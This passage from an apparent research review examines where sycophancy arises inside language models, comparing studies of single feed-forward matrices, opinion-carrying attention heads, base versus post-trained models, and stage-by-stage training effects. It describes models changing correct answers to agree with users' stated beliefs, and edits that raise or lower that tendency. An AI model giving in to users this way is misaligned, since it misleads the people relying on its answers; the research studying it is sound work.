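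*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most RL updates fall in the intermediate layers, not evenly across the network, and that the updates of two RL models at the same layer are nearly orthogonal. The second finding doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, since two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. The disagreement over layers may partly come from rounding. Representable values are closer together for smaller weights, so the same update is more likely to count as a change in a layer with smaller weights, and the number of changed weights per layer partly reflects how large the weights are.

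### Two accounts of sycophancy

Behaviour is a better test than weights of whether a site found in one model carries over to others, and researchers have studied one behaviour, sycophancy, in many models. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreeing with the user doesn't count if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

#### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

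Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces sycophancy to a single feed-forward weight matrix in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method rests on the fact that any matrix W equals a sum of simple components,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction v in the input, writes along one direction u in the output and has a strength σ. When Noël weakened the dominant part of the sum of these components in one layer, sycophancy fell by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it raised sycophancy on neutral prompts by 18 points.

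The companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël), selects the layer from the weights alone, by how clearly the dominant component stands out from the others. The same analysis correctly predicted that editing one layer would fail in Mistral 7B v0.3.

The test forces the model to choose between given answers. If there are two options, a damaged model that guesses would be sycophantic half the time. A 77-point fall in sycophancy must end at 23% or lower, so guessing can't explain the largest effects, though it could explain some smaller ones. Strong edits harmed other abilities, but in Gemma 4 E2B a suitable edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

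The dominant component of a matrix affects much of what passes through that layer, so it can control sycophancy without being specific to it. It probably existed before post-training, because instruction tuning changes most matrices by a few percent, which is seldom enough to create a new dominant component. Replacing each layer's matrix in the tuned model with its base version, then applying the same edit, would show whether the tuning of that matrix matters.

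#### Heads that carry the user's opinion

To find the attention heads involved, Chen and colleagues used science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user suggests a wrong option. They patched states from the plain prompt into the prompt with the user's opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion. This also changes the letter of the answer, but only because the right answer has a new label.

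In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads at layer 17 and above mattered whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so they seem to retrieve answers in general. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four most influential of these earlier heads reduced sycophancy from 100% of the selected cases to 13.5%. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

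The early "opinion heads" responded to more than a letter in the prompt. Eight of the top ten were the same when the questions had no options, when the user objected in a second turn, or when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten were the same, and some of the other heads suppressed the model's original answer.

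Chen and colleagues then repeated the patching on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. Across all early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model. For late heads, it rose by 1.01. They conclude that post-training amplifies the heads that carry an opinion and barely changes answer retrieval.

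The slope of 1.33 probably understates the amplification. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, so with a correlation of 0.68 the effects of early heads are

1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96

times as spread out in the tuned model. For late heads, the ratio is 1.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1.05. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model also had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model (0.116 compared with 0.051), though choosing them by their strength in the tuned model exaggerates this difference.

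A stronger effect may come from changes in the states the heads receive from earlier layers rather than in the heads' own weights, as with the hint-following heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

#### How often base models give in

The comparison includes only questions on which a stated wrong answer flipped both versions of Llama. Such cases may be unusual. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers, irrelevant facts and wrong examples. Base Llama 3.1 8B gave in to these cues 11 times, and its tuned version did so about 5,950 times. Base Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 models also rarely gave in. Base Qwen2.5 7B was the exception and gave in about one and a half times as often as its tuned version.

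These counts exaggerate the difference, because a model can only switch away from an answer it got right without the cue, and base models may have fewer such answers. In OLMo 2, for example, the base model switched about 4% as many times as the final model. Of the questions each model answered correctly without the cue, the base model switched on 5.3% and the SFT model on 57.7%, which is still a large difference (a ratio of about 9%).

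The prompts may explain why Chen and colleagues nevertheless found the mechanism in a base model. Their base prompt contains no user and presents "The answer is (B)" as a fact. The model then completes the same sentence, so repeating B is a natural continuation. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, gave base and tuned models the same prompts.

Their probe results match those of Chen and colleagues on one point, that suggested answers leave a clear trace in base models' internal states. These suggestions raised the probe's AUROC by 0.17 over a control without the cue, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other kinds of cue. Pretraining thus seems to enable a model to register an answer stated in the text, and post-training makes that answer influence the model's own.

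#### Can both accounts be right?

A single matrix and a group of heads can both control sycophancy if they are parts of the same process. Suppose a feed-forward matrix in layer 9 prepares the representation of an opinion, a few heads around layer 13 copy it to the last token, and later heads retrieve the answer it points to. Weakening the matrix or removing the heads would then reduce sycophancy. The matrix could also come after the heads and strengthen the signal they deliver. In either case, the behaviour can depend on several layers even though editing one is enough to suppress it.

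The accounts also partly agree on where concentration fails. In Mistral 7B v0.3, editing one matrix didn't work, and the opinion signal was spread over more heads than in Llama.

Researchers could connect the two accounts by weakening Noël's matrix and repeating Chen and colleagues' patching in the same model. If the opinion no longer reaches the last token, the matrix acts before the opinion heads. If the opinion still arrives but no longer redirects retrieval, the matrix acts after them. If the edit changes the model's choice without affecting this pathway, the two studies have found different ways of controlling the output.

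Researchers may find different sites partly because they use different methods. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, could decode the relevant signal from the residual stream and feed-forward blocks, but steering worked best in a small set of middle-layer heads. *When Truth Is Overridden* uses the logit lens and places the shift towards the user's answer in late layers. Chen and colleagues found the same late shift, but their patching showed that the user's opinion had arrived earlier in a form the logit lens can't detect.

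Sycophancy may also be several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement begin to diverge at about layer 10 and are almost at right angles by layer 25. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) distinguishes three modes of sycophancy that produce very similar text but use different attention circuits. Gupta and colleagues found that the directions for the same four kinds of cue were closely related in Qwen, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63, but almost unrelated in Llama, at 0.07. A circuit found for one cue in one model family is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a model from another family processes a different cue.

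### Which stage introduces a change

Most comparisons cover only the base model and the final version. Results from the few model lines with intermediate checkpoints suggest that different effects appear at different stages of post-training.

| Effect | Model | Where the main change appears |
|---|---|---|
| Judging negated statements correctly (Laubrock) | OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT |
| Giving in to misleading cues (Gupta and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | SFT |
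| Vectors that make the model perform a task (Davidson and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | SFT and DPO, little in RL |
| Overconfident token probabilities (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*) | Mistral 7B | DPO |

For misleading cues, the internal change also came early in post-training. In OLMo 2, the directions after SFT had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model, and predicted almost as well as the final directions which cues would mislead the model.

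SFT usually comes first in such comparisons, and RL might introduce some of the same changes if it came first instead. The weight studies can separate the effect of training order from that of the method because they include RL runs that start directly from a base model. In two such runs on Qwen3 8B, about 80% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 0.6% in an SFT run from the same base. The sparsity of RL updates therefore doesn't depend on earlier SFT. Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for negation or sycophancy.

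The effects of post-training depend on the data as well as the method. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that DPO made one Mistral model 3.6 times as sycophantic. In another, DPO on examples that reward disagreement cut sycophancy from 28% to 2%. The internal structures that Pandey measured barely changed in either case. Neither result should be taken as the general effect of DPO.

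### Larger models, mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models

Pandey's study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including larger models than most studies do. It compares the attention heads that respond most to a user's false belief with those that respond most to a false statement on its own. Between 40% and 87% of these top heads were the same. In an untuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, 7 of 15 matched, about ten times as many as expected by chance, so the overlap at least partly predates post-training.

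Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, whereas silencing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads lowers it. Pandey interprets these heads as a signal that the user is wrong, which the model overrides when it agrees. But silencing them left Gemma's accuracy in judging facts at about 70%, so the model must have other ways to recognise false statements.

Meta post-trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model twice, producing Llama 3.1 70B and later Llama 3.3 70B. Sycophancy fell from 39% of cases in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72, which fits the second view. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. The larger effect doesn't establish that the direction became more important, because the newer model had more room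 to get worse.

Model size changed the results of one intervention, disabling the shared heads. This had the expected effect in Mistral 7B but not in the 70B models, although restoring the heads' normal outputs still repaired the behaviour there. Pandey attributes this difference to redundancy. If larger models generally have more backup routes, they may not have the small sets of necessary heads found in 7B models.

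DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version. The difference could be due to model size, but it could also be due to a lower learning rate, which causes more updates to be lost in rounding.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison. They replace each feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few, so a layer no longer performs one fixed computation. In Mixtral 8x7B, the only such model in Pandey's study, 23 of the top 32 heads were shared, much as in ordinary models, but this design doesn't change the attention heads. Noël's single feed-forward matrix has no obvious counterpart in a layer with many experts.

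RL left 91.7% of the weights unchanged in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B-A3B and 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger one. Routing could explain some of this sparsity, since experts that process few training tokens have fewer chances to change.

In reasoning models, the computation that determines whether an answer is sycophantic may happen after the prompt. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested whether probes could predict a sycophantic answer. They were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 18 points as the model wrote its reasoning. Probes did 15.2 points better than text-only classifiers in an 8B Llama model but 8.7 points worse in Falcon-H1R, so the reasoning text itself may carry the effect there.

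Gupta and colleagues also found in a pilot test that when models reasoned before answering, the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to those for immediate answers. Their main result is that the signal for misleading cues is strongest at a relative depth of 0.55 to 0.74 in five model families, but that finding applies only to single-letter answers.

### Which models the evidence covers

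Most of the evidence comes from Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The findings that base and post-trained models use simple facts at the same sites come mainly from Llama and Mistral, while most stage-by-stage results come from the OLMo and Tülu lines. Zhou's finding that late changes depend on earlier ones has broader support, with positive results from models in five families, including a 32B Qwen model. Most comparisons of 70B models' internal states before and after post-training use Llama.

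Closed frontier models are almost absent from this research because outside researchers can study only their outputs, not their internal states or training checkpoints.
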